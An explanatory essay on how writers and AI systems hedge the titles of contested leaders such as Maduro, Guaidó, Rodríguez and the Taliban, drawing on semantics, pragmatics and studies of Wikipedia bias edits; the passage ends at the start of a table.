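# Hedged Titles for Contested Leaders in AI-Generated Text

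## What a leader's title claims, and when it needs a hedge

U.S. forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Calling him "President" in that sentence implies that he held the presidency at the time, which the U.S. government had denied since January 2019. The Venezuelan opposition said he had lost the last election by a wide margin, while his ministers and generals treated him as head of state. A writer who uses the title without a hedge appears to side with the ministers, even if unintentionally.

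Writers who want to stay out of the dispute usually add a hedge to the title, such as "self-declared president", "de facto authorities", "acting prime minister" or "Taliban-appointed governor". A hedge is a word or clause that limits what the writer commits to by using the title. Journalists and diplomats have long used hedges, and chatbots and other AI systems now use them too, in answers to people on every side.

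### Four facts in one word

A leader's title normally conveys four facts. All four are true of the president of France and the prime minister of Japan, so nobody needs to ask which ones are meant.

*Effective control* is actual command of the territory, the security forces and the administration. In practice, a leader has it when soldiers and tax offices follow their orders. WTOP News reported in *Delcy Rodríguez asume formalmente como presidenta encargada y rechaza “agresión militar ilegítima”* (2026) that the day after the raid on Caracas, Venezuela's defence minister backed Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez. That support did much to decide who would run the country's institutions.

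*Legal entitlement* is the right to the office under the country's constitution or law. Lawyers call someone with this right the *de jure* president, from the Latin for "by right". Rival camps often cite the same constitution. In Venezuela, Maduro pointed to his 2018 re-election, while Juan Guaidó, the head of the opposition-led legislature, pointed to Article 233. Miliard (2021) explains in *Venezuelan Presidential Crisis (2019)* that under this article, the legislature's president becomes acting president if the legislature certifies that the head of state has abandoned his post.

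*Recognition* is another state's acceptance of a person or body as the government of a country. Each state decides for itself, so states can disagree about who governs a country. In American courts, recognition determines who may appoint lawyers for a foreign state, answer lawsuits against it and defend its property (MercoPress, *EE.UU. formaliza el reconocimiento de Delcy Rodríguez como única autoridad de Venezuela*, 2026).

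A leader may claim less than others will grant, and because people don't expect this, the *leader's own claim* is easy to overlook. After Venezuela's Supreme Court ordered Rodríguez to take over, she insisted that the country had only one president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Martí Noticias' *Férrea defensora del chavismo Delcy Rodríguez asume la presidencia interina de Venezuela*. She then took her oath as the vice-president of the "constitutional president". Two months later the United States told a court in New York that it recognised her as Venezuela's sole head of state.

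A leader counts as contested when only some of these four facts hold. Harsh or unelected rule does not by itself make a leader contested. The king of Saudi Arabia never stood for election, but he commands the state, holds the throne under its basic law and receives ambassadors from most of the world, so his title needs no hedge.

### Bare titles, hedges and editorialising

A *bare title* is a title with no qualifier. Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe (2026) used one on the day of the raid, writing "Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro" in *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela*.

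A *premodifier* is a hedge placed before the title, such as "acting" in "acting President Delcy Rodríguez," which the Associated Press wrote in ABC News' *As her 180-day mandate expires, Venezuela's acting leader defends quake response* (2026). This hedge adds one word and leaves open who decided she was acting president.

An *attributive clause* is longer and names who made or certified the claim. The Argentine newspaper La Nación wrote in *Edmundo González Urrutia volvió a Venezuela tras dos años de exilio* (2026) that the opposition and several countries recognise Edmundo González, the opposition's 2024 candidate, as "president-elect". A reader who distrusts the opposition can accept that sentence, since it only reports who recognises him.

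*Editorialising* means conveying one's own judgement of a dispute while appearing only to report it. In *Delcy Rodríguez, quien habría entregado a Maduro, ocupa presidencia de Venezuela*, a news story about Rodríguez's oath, the Miami newspaper Diario Las Américas called Maduro "the dictator" and put Rodríguez's new title in quotation marks. Maduro may deserve the word, but the newspaper passed that judgement in the middle of a sentence about a court hearing, with no evidence beside it.

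### Venezuela since 2018

Maduro had been president for five years when he won a second term on 20 May 2018. Many opposition parties were banned or boycotted the vote, and Miliard puts Maduro's share at 68 percent on a turnout of less than half. Maduro took the oath on 10 January 2019. The National Assembly, Venezuela's legislature, declared his re-election illegitimate, and on 23 January Guaidó swore himself in as acting president at a large demonstration in Caracas. The United States recognised Guaidó at once, but the army stayed with Maduro. By April, by Miliard's count, 54 countries had recognised Guaidó and 22 still recognised Maduro.

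Guaidó's claim lasted four years. In the last days of 2022, opposition lawmakers voted 72 to 29 to dissolve his interim government. The following week, a State Department official confirmed that the United States no longer recognized him as president, according to Axios' *U.S. no longer recognizes Guaidó as Venezuela's president, Biden official confirms*.

Maduro faced González, a retired ambassador, in the July 2024 election. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner, but the opposition published evidence of a González landslide. ETV Bharat's *Edmundo González, Widely Recognised Venezuela's Last Presidential Election Winner, Returns* (2026) describes that evidence as ample and credible. González fled to Spain that September, and Maduro began a third term in January 2025.

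After the American raid a year later, the Supreme Court ordered Rodríguez to take over, and she took the oath on 5 January 2026. Venezuela's constitution lets a vice-president fill a temporary absence for 90 days, which the National Assembly can extend by another 90. The full 180 days ran out on 3 July. She was still in office on 1 December, when she presented a recovery and debt plan to the assembly, and no election date had been set, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Unveils Three-Phase Recovery Plan* (2026). González returned to Caracas two days after Rodríguez's speech.

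### Afghanistan since 2021

The Taliban, an Islamist movement that had governed most of Afghanistan until 2001, seized the country again on 15 August 2021 as American and NATO troops withdrew. That September, it announced a cabinet of acting ministers under an acting prime minister, Hassan Akhund. The Taliban's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, ranks above them all, and his edicts set the law.

Russia recognised the Taliban government in July 2025. The next month Akhundzada told his ministers to drop the word "acting" from their titles, as the Associated Press reported in PBS NewsHour's *Taliban leader warns God will severely punish Afghans ungrateful for Islamic rule* (2025). No other state had recognised the government by the fifth anniversary of the takeover, according to AFP's *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban government builds diplomacy* (2026), nor by November 2026, according to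 IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026). China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan have each accepted a Taliban ambassador without recognising the government.

### Which leader had which fact

None of these leaders has held all four facts beyond dispute.

| Leader and period | Effective control | Legal entitlement | Recognition | Own claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
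| Maduro, January 2019 to January 2023 | Yes | In dispute (2018 election) | Split; 22 states in April 2019 | President |
| Guaidó, same period | No | In dispute (Article 233) | Split; 54 states in April 2019, fewer later | Acting president |
| Maduro, January 2025 to January 2026 | Yes | In dispute (2024 count) | Split; none from the United States | President |
| González, since July 2024 | No | In dispute; strong evidence that he won, but he never took office | Several states, as winner or president-elect | "President of the Venezuelans" (January 2026); "custodian of a mandate" (December 2026) |
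| Rodríguez, since January 2026 | Yes, under heavy American influence | In dispute, more so since 3 July 2026 | United States, from March 2026 | Acting president |
| Taliban leadership, since August 2021 | Yes | None under the constitution of the republic they overthrew | Russia only, from July 2025 | Government of the Islamic Emirate |

More than fifty governments recognised Guaidó, but in Axios's judgement he "never truly held the levers of power" in Caracas. The Taliban control Kabul, but only one government recognises them. A hedge that suits one of them will misdescribe the other, so choosing the right hedge matters as much as deciding to use one.

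Some entries in the table are less certain than they look. Rodríguez runs the ministries, but the United States has controlled Venezuela's oil revenue through its Treasury since the raid, and analysts have described the arrangement as a "quasi-tutelage", according to MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026). Her legal position also has weak points. When her 180-day mandate ran out, trade unions called protests against a "usurpation" of power, and jurists cited in Lombardi's *Delcy Rodríguez como encargada del régimen acentúa la crisis institucional en Venezuela* (2026) argued that the constitution required her to leave and elections to follow. She was vice-president because Maduro had appointed her, so anyone who thinks he lost in 2024 has reason to doubt her title as well. Much of the opposition had also boycotted the election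 of the parliament that received her oath, and the largest opposition coalition regards that parliament as illegitimate, as ČT24, the Czech public news channel, noted at the time.

The United States recognised Delcy Rodríguez as head of state even though she had sworn her oath as the deputy of Maduro, whom it did not recognise. 2001online's *Con este documento EEUU reconoce a Delcy Rodríguez como jefa de Estado* (2026) quotes the letter in which the State Department recognised Rodríguez and confirmed that it had not recognised Maduro as head of state since 23 January 2019.

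Reports differ on what status the United States had granted González before that. ČT24 reported that it had recognised him as president, while ETV Bharat and MercoPress reported only that it had recognised him as the winner of the election. The second account fits the court papers better, since according to 2001online the letter of March 2026 told judges to stop treating the legislature elected in 2015 as Venezuela's authority. If the United States had considered González president, that legislature would probably not have kept that role. A careful writer would therefore avoid calling him "the US-recognised president" and write that the United States recognised his victory.

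A reasonable test for whether a title needs a hedge is whether readers will assume the leader has something he lacks, such as control or recognition, and whether the sentence depends on it. A report that Maduro moved troops in 2021 needed no hedge by this test, because it depended on control, which he had. But a bare "President Maduro" would have misled readers in a report on who could speak for Citgo, the Venezuelan-owned oil refiner in the United States, because that depended on recognition. The test shows where a hedge gives readers information they need, but a bare title that passes it is not always safe, because some readers will hear an endorsement anyway.

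### Why AI systems face the choice so often

A newspaper can settle its wording in a style guide for a readership it knows, but an AI system has no such readership. A Maduro loyalist in Caracas and an exile in Miami may both ask the same model who the president of Venezuela is. A one-sentence reply leaves little room to set out four facts, so the title has to convey most of that information. The audience is already considerable. According to Reuters Institute figures in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 7 percent of people who get news online use AI assistants for it, as do 15 percent of those under 25.

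Sources use different titles for contested leaders, so a system that copies the title from whichever page it retrieves also adopts that page's politics. For Rodríguez's oath, a web search can turn up the Miami report that uses "dictator", but also ABNA's *Delcy Rodríguez jura como presidenta encargada de Venezuela*, in which the Iranian news agency calls Maduro the "constitutional president" in its own voice. "Constitutional" is the opposite of a hedge, because it commits the writer to more than "president" alone does. Less partisan outlets vary too. Rodríguez is "acting President" in the Associated Press's text, "acting leader" in the headline above it and "interim president" in The Rio Times. For Afghanistan, AFP alternates between "Taliban authorities" and "Taliban government", IANS also writes "regime", and speakers at the UN Security Council prefer "the de facto authorities", as The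 Siasat Daily's *Taliban reaches out to world despite isolation, sanctions and rights concerns* records.

Sources also go out of date. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* examined an exchange in which ChatGPT denied the raid on Caracas hours after it happened. That version's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, was September 2024. *Wired* called such errors expected for that reason. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, was less satisfied with this explanation, because a cutoff alone would make every answer stale and the answers it collected were inconsistent. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, relays that Perplexity also got the news wrong that morning, while Claude and Google did not.

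Undisputed titles can also be out of date. When public broadcasters tested AI assistants, DW found that some answers named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. A hedge would not have corrected those answers. When a leader's title is both contested and out of date, careful wording can hide the outdated fact. A model whose knowledge stopped in September 2024 could write in early 2026 that Venezuela's president was Maduro, "whom the electoral council declared winner". The quoted clause would be accurate, but the sentence would omit that Maduro was in a jail in Brooklyn.

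## How to tell a neutral hedge from an editorial one

An accurate hedge can still favor one side. Anyone who calls himself president is literally a self-declared president, including the president of France, but a newspaper that called him that would seem to be mocking him. Readers would infer the mockery from the writer's decision to add the word, since the dictionary meaning of "self-declared" contains none.

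### What a modifier does to a title

Linguists classify modifiers by how they affect the noun's meaning. The scheme goes back to work in the 1970s by Hans Kamp, Terence Parsons and others. *Compositionality and coercion in semantics* (Partee, 2007) gives the standard version.

Some modifiers leave the noun true. A skillful surgeon is a surgeon, and an elected president is a president. Linguists call these adjectives *subsective* because the things that the adjective and noun describe together (AN) are a subset of the things that the noun describes alone (N), or AN ⊆ N.

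Other modifiers indicate that the noun does not apply. A fake gun is not a gun, so the set of fake guns and the set of guns have no members in common (AN ∩ N = ∅), and the adjective is *privative*. "Former" rules out the noun only for the present, since a former senator was once a senator but no longer is.

An alleged murderer may or may not be a murderer, so "alleged" implies neither that the noun applies nor that it doesn't. Partee classes the word as *plain non-subsective*, along with "disputed", "putative" and "questionable".

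Partee herself doubts that any adjective is truly privative. The question "Is that gun real or fake?" makes sense only if "gun" can cover fake guns. She argues that "fake" stretches the noun to include imitations and then picks them out. Guerrini, in *Keeping fake simple*, defends the older view that a fake P is meant to resemble a P but is not one. The dispute is relevant to titles because people stretch "president" too, as González did in January 2026 when he called himself "President of the Venezuelans" without meaning that the army obeyed him.

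A gun is also a simpler case than a president, who can have control without entitlement, or entitlement without recognition. Whether an "X president" holds the presidency can therefore depend on whether we mean control, entitlement or recognition. Nayak, Kowarsky and colleagues suggest a way to deal with this in *A Dictionary of Nonsubsective Adjectives*. They ask both whether the noun still applies and how many of its essential properties remain once the adjective is added. A former president probably keeps most of a president's properties except being in office, while a fictional cat keeps almost none of a cat's.

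Their dictionary has 60 entries, including "disputed" and "so-called" but not "self-declared", "acting" or "de facto". The table applies the same question to hedges that writers attach to leaders, and to a few ordinary modifiers for comparison.

| Modifier | Does such a president hold the presidency? | What the words state | What readers may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected | Yes | He won a vote | His rival did not |
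| Constitutional | Yes | He holds the office by right | Any rival is a usurper |
| US-backed | Yes | The United States supports him | He would fall without that support |
| Taliban-appointed, Russian-installed (mostly of governors) | Yes, he does the job | Who gave him the post | Local people had no say |
| Acting, interim, caretaker | He exercises its powers for a time | The arrangement is temporary | Somebody had the authority to make it |
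| De facto | In practice, yes | He has control | He has no right to it |
| Disputed | Open | People disagree about his title | The objections are serious |
| Self-declared, self-proclaimed | Open | He announced it himself | Nobody else agrees |
| So-called | Open | Some people call him president | They are wrong |
| "Whom the electoral council declared winner" | Open | What the council did | Depends on whether the reader trusts the council |
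| President-elect | Not yet | He won and has not taken office | He will take office |
| Former | No longer | He used to hold it | Little |
| Fake | No | He does not hold it | He is deceiving people |

A writer who calls someone a "US-backed president" commits to the title as fully as one who writes "president", even though the longer phrase sounds more distant. The same is true of "embattled" and "authoritarian". None of these words expresses doubt about whether the person is president.

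Whether an attributive clause is neutral depends on the words before it. "Maduro, whom the electoral council declared winner" leaves open whether he is the legitimate president, but "President Maduro, whom the electoral council declared winner" presents him as president. Translation can also change whether a title is neutral. The Spanish *presidente electo* means "president-elect", and a careless translator who writes "elected president" wrongly implies that González has held the office.

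Specialists don't always agree on how to classify a word. Partee counts "would-be" among the adjectives that negate the noun, while Nayak and colleagues class it with those that express uncertainty.

### What a hedge implies

The last column of the table covers what the words imply but do not state. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) drew a distinction that linguists still use between what a speaker says and what he *implicates*, or conveys without saying it. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and the speaker replies that he is doing well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Strictly, the last remark means only that the friend has stayed out of prison so far. The listener will still wonder why the speaker mentioned it, and may decide that the friend is the type to be tempted by other people's money.

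Grice explained such guesses by assuming that people in a conversation cooperate. Listeners expect a remark to be relevant, well founded and as informative as the conversation requires. He also proposed a rule against giving more information than that, but was unsure about it because the extra information might only waste time. He noted, however, that it can also mislead listeners, who assume there is a point to it.

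"Self-declared" tells the reader little, because most people who hold an office have at some time declared that they hold it. A reader who assumes the writer had a reason for including the word will probably infer that nobody else recognised the claim. That would have been wrong about Guaidó, whom more than fifty governments recognised.

"De facto" means only "in fact", but readers take it to mean that a leader lacks the legal right to office. A president who won fairly and commands the army is president *de facto* as well as *de jure*, but nobody describes him that way, because the plain title is shorter and tells readers more. When a writer adds "de facto", readers therefore assume that the plain title doesn't apply.

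"Self-declared president" may imply that others don't recognise the title, but a writer can cancel that implication without contradiction, as in "the self-declared president, whom fifty governments also recognise". The doubt implied by "so-called" is harder to cancel because it seems to be part of the word's conventional meaning. Grice observed that some implications work this way. A speaker who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" commits himself, by using "therefore", to a link between being English and being brave. Nayak and colleagues define "so-called" as "doubtful or suspect", even though they class it as a word that leaves open whether the noun applies.

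Experiments support Grice's point about unneeded words. In *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) showed that when a statement is redundant, readers infer something that would make it informative. For example, people told that Lisa went swimming and brought her swimsuit may infer that she usually forgets it. *Modeling atypicality inferences in pragmatic reasoning* reports that these inferences are stronger when the redundant remark stands out, for example because it ends in an exclamation mark. Hedges in headlines and quotation marks around titles also stand out, so readers probably infer more from them than from the same doubt in the middle of a paragraph.

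A single unnecessary adjective can also convey an extra message. *Developmental Changes in Children's Processing of Redundant Modifiers in Definite Object Descriptions* gives the example of a mother who tells her son to be careful with "the big wine gum" when there is only one wine gum in sight. He doesn't need "big" to find the sweet, so he can work out that she is warning him about choking.

But people often give more detail than they need to, and listeners often let it pass. In the experiments in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, listeners noticed that one speaker used longer descriptions than another, but they did not draw wider conclusions about how informative that speaker was, even when the experimenters stressed that the extra words were unhelpful. The experiments tested what listeners later expected of a speaker, so a single phrase could still have implied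 something when they heard it. Still, the results give some reason to think that readers get used to a routine hedge. Someone who reads "acting President Delcy Rodríguez" every day for months will probably stop asking why "acting" is there.

### Three tests for a hedge

A neutral hedge must state something acceptable and imply nothing harmful, and its user must apply it evenly. Each requirement needs its own test.

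The *acceptance test* is whether informed people on each side could accept the words as true. "Constitutional president" fails for Maduro because his opponents deny that he is one. "Who took the oath in January 2019" passes because even people who thought the oath worthless agree that he took it. The test is limited to informed people to exclude those who deny public events.

This test can give the wrong answer when the evidence is lopsided. There is strong evidence that González won in 2024, but Maduro's ministers would not accept a sentence that said so. If their refusal settled the matter, any government could keep a fact out of print by denying it. The writer should report the evidence, say who rejects it, and accept that the sentence will not please both sides.

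The *suggestion test* is whether the hedge suggests a verdict without stating it. One way to apply it is to delete the hedge and check whether the sentence has lost information the reader needed. For example, "Afghanistan's unelected leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada" passes the acceptance test because the adjective is true and the Taliban do not claim that he won an election. But in a report about an earthquake, "unelected" adds nothing about the earthquake, so a reader will take it to mean that he should not be governing.

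The *reversal test* is whether the writer would use the same hedge for a leader on the other side with the same combination of control, entitlement, recognition and own claim. A newspaper that calls Akhundzada "unelected" should be willing to call the king of Saudi Arabia that too. If its editors object that the king's case is different because nearly every state recognises his government, then recognition was their real concern, and they should have written that only Russia recognises the Taliban.

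Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a paper about language models, define bias in much the same way, as inconsistent treatment that favours one side. In their view, someone who says he hates cats is not necessarily biased against them if he dislikes all animals equally. They count adding caveats to only one side as a form of bias, but point out that each caveat may be defensible on its own. Because the pattern shows only across many texts, the reversal test works poorly on a single article, and a critic needs the same writer's coverage of both leaders.

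A writer can also easily pass the reversal test by hedging every leader's title. In Phan and colleagues' scheme, a uniformly cautious model scores well for balance and badly for helpfulness. A newspaper that put "disputed" before every president's title would be even-handed, but its readers could not tell from the title that the presidency is contested in Venezuela and not in France.

### What Wikipedia's editors changed

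Wikipedia's *neutral point of view* (NPOV) policy requires articles to represent all significant published views fairly and in proportion. The "Words to watch" page in its manual of style warns editors that "supposed", "apparent", "alleged" and "purported" can imply that a statement is inaccurate. It permits "alleged" where someone has asserted wrongdoing but no one has yet established it, as with a person awaiting trial, provided that the article makes clear who is making the accusation. The page also warns about "so-called", because it can mean commonly named, falsely named or contentiously named, and readers can't easily tell which. It recommends plain "called" for the first meaning and an explanation with a source for the others. It also warns about quotation marks that do not enclose a quotation.

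Most of this guidance restates the suggestion test. Attributing an accusation helps a text pass the acceptance test, because people who reject the accusation can usually agree on who made it.

*Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) examined how Wikipedia editors remove bias. The study took 7,464 articles whose neutrality editors had disputed, with about 2.7 million saved revisions. It selected edits whose comments mentioned "POV" or "NPOV" and whose old and new wording each had five words or fewer, which left 16,819 edits.

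In a sample of 100 of these edits, 57 dealt with *framing bias*, which comes from loaded or one-sided words. One editor changed "liberated" to "captured" in a sentence about Israeli forces taking the eastern half of Jerusalem. The other 43 dealt with *epistemological bias*, in which the wording makes a statement seem more or less certain than it should. One of these edits changed "claimed" to "stated", because "claimed" casts doubt on the speaker.

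| Type of bias | Edits per 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: one-sided terms | 38 | "liberated" for "captured" |
| Framing: intensifiers | 19 | "fantastic" for "accurate" |
| Epistemological: entailments | 25 | "murdered" for "killed" |
| Epistemological: assertive verbs | 11 | "claimed" for "stated" |
| Epistemological: hedges | 4 | "possibly higher" for "higher" |
| Epistemological: factive verbs | 3 | "revealed" for "indicated" |

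Recasens and colleagues classed four edits in a hundred as hedges, but that figure is a poor guide to how much hedged titles matter. They used the category for words such as "may" and "possibly", and would perhaps have filed a phrase like "self-styled president" under one-sided terms, their largest group. Four examples are also too few to support a percentage.

The direction of the changes is more informative, because editors added some hedges and removed others. One editor changed "will" to "may" in a prediction that eliminating the profit motive would slow medical innovation. Another deleted "possibly" from a sentence about the standard of living in rural areas. Recasens and colleagues concluded that a writer can introduce bias by casting doubt on something generally accepted or by presupposing something that is not. A hedge on an undisputed title would introduce the first kind of bias.

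To test how easily a biased word can be found, they then trained a statistical model, a logistic regression, to rank the words in a sentence by how likely each was to be the one the editor had changed. On 230 new sentences, its first guess was right 34 percent of the time, and the right word was among its first three guesses 59 percent of the time. Random guessing scored 2 percent. Picking words from Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid scored only 10 percent, which suggests that a list of banned hedges would not help an editor much. Many words are loaded only on a particular topic, such as "orthodox" in a test sentence about Christians who reject the doctrine of the Trinity.

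People did little better. The researchers showed each sentence to ten paid online workers, all native English speakers, and asked them to type the word that made it biased. Individual answers were right 30 percent of the time, and the most popular answer for each sentence was right 37 percent of the time. An answer counted as right if it was the word the Wikipedia editor had changed, so some wrong answers may have identified a bias the editor missed.

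Later software did well at a different task, picking out biased statements. In *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language*, Hube and Fetahu (2019) trained a neural network to do this, and about 92 percent of the statements it flagged were biased. That figure doesn't count the biased statements it missed, and an editor would still have to work out which word to change in a flagged statement.

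### What readers do with a hedge

The Wikipedia study measured whether people can spot a slanted word when asked to. Ordinary readers are not looking for slant, and what they believe after reading a hedged sentence matters more. Pavlick and Callison-Burch came closer to measuring that in *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives*.

They took the 60 adjectives that Nayak and colleagues had collected and found ten sentences containing each one in a large body of news text. They then deleted the adjective and asked five people how likely the shorter sentence was to be true, given the longer one, on a scale from −2 (a definite contradiction) to 2 (a definite consequence). They also ran the comparison in reverse, adding the adjective to the shorter sentence. They used another 100 randomly chosen phrases to see how people treat ordinary adjectives.

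When an ordinary adjective was deleted, the judges said the sentence still held in 96 percent of cases. They said the same in 80 percent of cases when the deleted word was "alleged", "disputed" or "so-called", although in theory they should have answered that they couldn't tell, since these words leave open whether the noun applies.

One sentence reported that Swiss officials had opened an investigation into a man's "alleged role". Deleting "alleged" changes little, because officials can investigate a man's role whether or not he had one. Deleting a hedge matters when the sentence depends on whether the hedged description is true. Deleting "mock" from "mock debate" changes little, since a politician who took part in one did, for most purposes, take part in a debate. But if guards staged a prisoner's mock execution, deleting "mock" would falsely imply that the prisoner was executed.

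None of these experiments was designed to test leaders' titles, so any lesson for titles is an inference. A reader of "the disputed president met the ambassador" would probably agree that the president met the ambassador, and might remember him as the president. The hedge matters more in "the disputed president signed away the oil fields", because the signature is valid only if he has the authority to sign. If this is right, a hedge in a routine sentence protects a writer less than it seems to, and a writer who needs readers to remember that a leader lacks recognition should give that fact its own sentence.

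The judges also read whole sentences one at a time and answered a question about logic. No one asked them whether the adjective changed their opinion of the person it described, which is what the suggestion test is about. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which suggests that readers differ in how much weight they give such words.

### The objection that no wording is neutral

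All three tests assume that some wordings are neutral or close to it. A sceptic can reply that a hedge sounds like doubt, a bare title like endorsement, and a name with no title like a snub.

Pavlick and Callison-Burch noticed that people treat a fake ID as a kind of ID, but take a plain "ID" to rule out a fake. They suggested, but did not test, that speakers have a duty to say when an ID is fake, so silence implies that it is genuine. A bare "president" may work the same way. If readers expect a warning when a title is in doubt, they will take a title without a hedge to mean that there is no doubt.

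Some wordings are still more slanted than others. In the Wikipedia experiment, two workers looking at the same sentence chose the same word 41 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if they had picked at random. They often disagreed, but they were plainly responding to something in the text. A supporter and an opponent of the Venezuelan government might disagree about whether "acting president" is fair to Rodríguez, but both could easily say which way "dictator" leans. The tests only require comparing the slant of wordings a writer could actually use.

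The sceptic is also right that a judgment about a hedge can become outdated. Once Rodríguez's 180-day mandate ran out, calling her "acting president" also implied a position on whether she could lawfully stay. An editor who approved the phrase in January 2026 needed to review it again in July.

The objection is strongest against labels, which reduce a dispute to a word or two. A writer who can't find a fair label can omit the title and state the relevant fact, as in "Delcy Rodríguez, who has run Venezuela's government since January 2026". Her opponents can accept this wording because they object to the very fact it states. However, the clause uses eight words where "acting president" uses two, so it is usually too long to repeat at every mention.

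## “Self-declared”, “self-proclaimed” and “so-called”

A writer can add one word, "self-declared", "self-proclaimed" or "self-styled", to report that a leader gave himself the title. A writer who uses "so-called" or puts the title in quotation marks is commenting on whether he deserves it.

### How much distance each word adds

The usual order, from least distance to most, is "self-declared", "self-proclaimed", "self-styled", "so-called" and quotation marks. Learners' dictionaries, which label disapproving words, offer some evidence for this order. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary labels *self-proclaimed* "often disapproving" and defines it as giving yourself a title "without the agreement or permission of other people". It labels *self-styled* "disapproving" and adds to the definition "especially when you do not have the right to do it".

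Other dictionaries differ from Oxford. Britannica Dictionary labels *self-proclaimed* "usually disapproving" but gives *self-styled* no label and lists "self-proclaimed" as a synonym, which reverses Oxford's order. The Collins English Dictionary marks neither word as disapproving.

The case for putting "self-declared" first is even weaker. Hostile writers use it too, although it should sound drier than "self-proclaimed", since "declare" is the ordinary verb for announcing an election result and "proclaim" suggests ceremony. *Once Again, Mainstream Media Get It Wrong on Venezuela*, an article in The Nation, called Juan Guaidó the "self-declared president" and described his attempt to oust Nicolás Maduro as a coup.

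"Self-described" and "self-appointed" are easy to confuse with these terms. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary doesn't label "self-described" as disapproving, but the word suits a label like "computer geek" better than "president", since describing yourself as president isn't the same as claiming the office. "Self-appointed" is harsher than "self-declared" because it means that nobody else had a part in the appointment, which Guaidó's supporters denied.

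Dictionaries confirm the ambiguity in "so-called" that Wikipedia's style manual warns about. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary's *so-called* gives two meanings, one in which the speaker thinks a word is inappropriate and another that introduces the usual name for something, as in the so-called School of London. Collins's *so-called* gives a single definition and notes that the word is used especially when the speaker thinks the name is incorrect. The neutral meaning hardly fits before a leader's title, because readers already know the word "president" and will take "so-called president" as a sneer.

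Quotation marks are similarly ambiguous, since a writer may simply be quoting. When they express doubt, editors call them *scare quotes*. *‘Scare’ tactics* (2013), a Columbia Journalism Review language column, cites the Chicago Manual of Style's explanation that the marks imply "This is not my term". The column also notes that some style guides consider "so-called" with quotation marks redundant, which suggests that the two have much the same effect. Quotation marks come last in the order mainly because a writer can put them around a title at every mention without adding a word or giving a reason.

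This evidence supports two groups better than a five-step scale. The "self-" words leave open whether the title is valid, even if they sound disapproving, while "so-called" and scare quotes express the writer's own doubt. Dictionaries differ on the order within each group. Writers also combine the groups. In *High time to end the Juan Guaido farce*, the British socialist newspaper Morning Star captioned a photograph with "self-declared 'interim president'" and called Guaido an "unelected stooge" in the article beneath.

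### The dispute over Guaidó's title

Guaidó became president of the National Assembly on 5 January 2019. According to the U.S. Congressional Research Service, he said on 11 January that he was willing to serve as interim president until an election, and intelligence police briefly detained him two days later. Under his leadership, the assembly passed resolutions that declared Maduro no longer the legitimate president and set out a framework for a transitional government. Venezuela's Supreme Court, which MPR News (2019) described as packed with Maduro loyalists, declared Guaidó and the assembly's other leaders illegitimate.

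Atlanta Black Star's *Opposition Leader Backed by Trump Administration Declares Himself Interim President* called Guaidó's oath of 23 January "symbolic" and described the powers he assumed as ones "he says are his right" under two articles of the constitution. The U.S. statement of recognition, issued in Trump's name, instead credited the National Assembly with invoking the constitution and declaring the presidency vacant, and did not mention the oath in that account.

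Many governments recognised Guaidó quickly. The Human Rights Foundation's *Venezuela* (2019), a press release from the day of the oath, listed eleven that had already done so. In *First State Department Briefing on Venezuela* (Abrams, 2019), Elliott Abrams, the American envoy for Venezuela, put the number at 48 by 7 February. By his third briefing, on 5 March, he was citing 54. When a reporter there pointed out that more than 130 countries had not recognised Guaidó, Abrams replied that very few of them really supported Maduro and that others were worried about debts or about their citizens in Venezuela.

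Many news organisations called Guaidó "opposition leader" or "self-proclaimed" president during these weeks, and the State Department objected. *Interim President Juan Guaido's Return to Venezuela* (Pompeo, 2019) used "Interim President" in its heading and in each of its first three paragraphs. That same month Robert Palladino, the department's deputy spokesman, accused journalists who would not use the title of falling into the "narrative of a dictator who has usurped the position of the presidency", as quoted in the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Media Takes Party Line From the Kremlin on Venezuela*.

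The Free Beacon also quoted the Washington Post's reasons for hesitating, which were that 54 countries were less than a third of the world's total, that Maduro could still fill his rallies and that the military command still backed him. These reasons concern recognition and control, but the Free Beacon replied mostly about entitlement, arguing that Article 233 had made Guaidó president regardless of what the army did. It also noted that the Russian state outlet Sputnik wrote "self-proclaimed interim president" where CNN wrote "self-declared interim president", and treated the resemblance as damning. But an outlet can share a phrase with Sputnik without sharing its opinion, and the phrase should be judged by what readers learn from it.

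In *We should stop calling Juan Guaidó the ‘self-proclaimed’ president of Venezuela*, Santí and Bratter's letters to the Los Angeles Times, Enrico Santí called "self-proclaimed" "misleading and denigrating". He cited Article 233, along with Article 333, which keeps the constitution valid even when acts of force prevent its observance, and Article 350, which calls on the people to reject attempts to thwart democratic institutions.

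Critics on the left made the opposite complaint. *US Officials, Media Falsely Present Venezuela’s Guaido as ‘Duly Elected President’*, on the site Antiwar.com, accused Pompeo and parts of the press of inventing an election victory. *Propaganda*, in the left-wing People's World, pointed out a similar error by CNN, which had implied that Guaidó won a presidential election, although he had never run in one. After readers ridiculed the line on social media, CNN corrected it to say that he "declared himself interim president".

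The labels for Guaidó are easier to judge beside those the same outlets gave Maduro. NPR's *U.S. Recognizes Opposition Leader As Venezuela's Head Of State* (2019) opened with "two men claiming to be president", which uses the same verb for both. Common Dreams (2019), a left-wing site, and *The Path to Stability in Venezuela is Narrow Indeed*, from the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington think tank, labeled the two men less evenly.

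| Outlet | Guaidó | Maduro |
|---|---|---|
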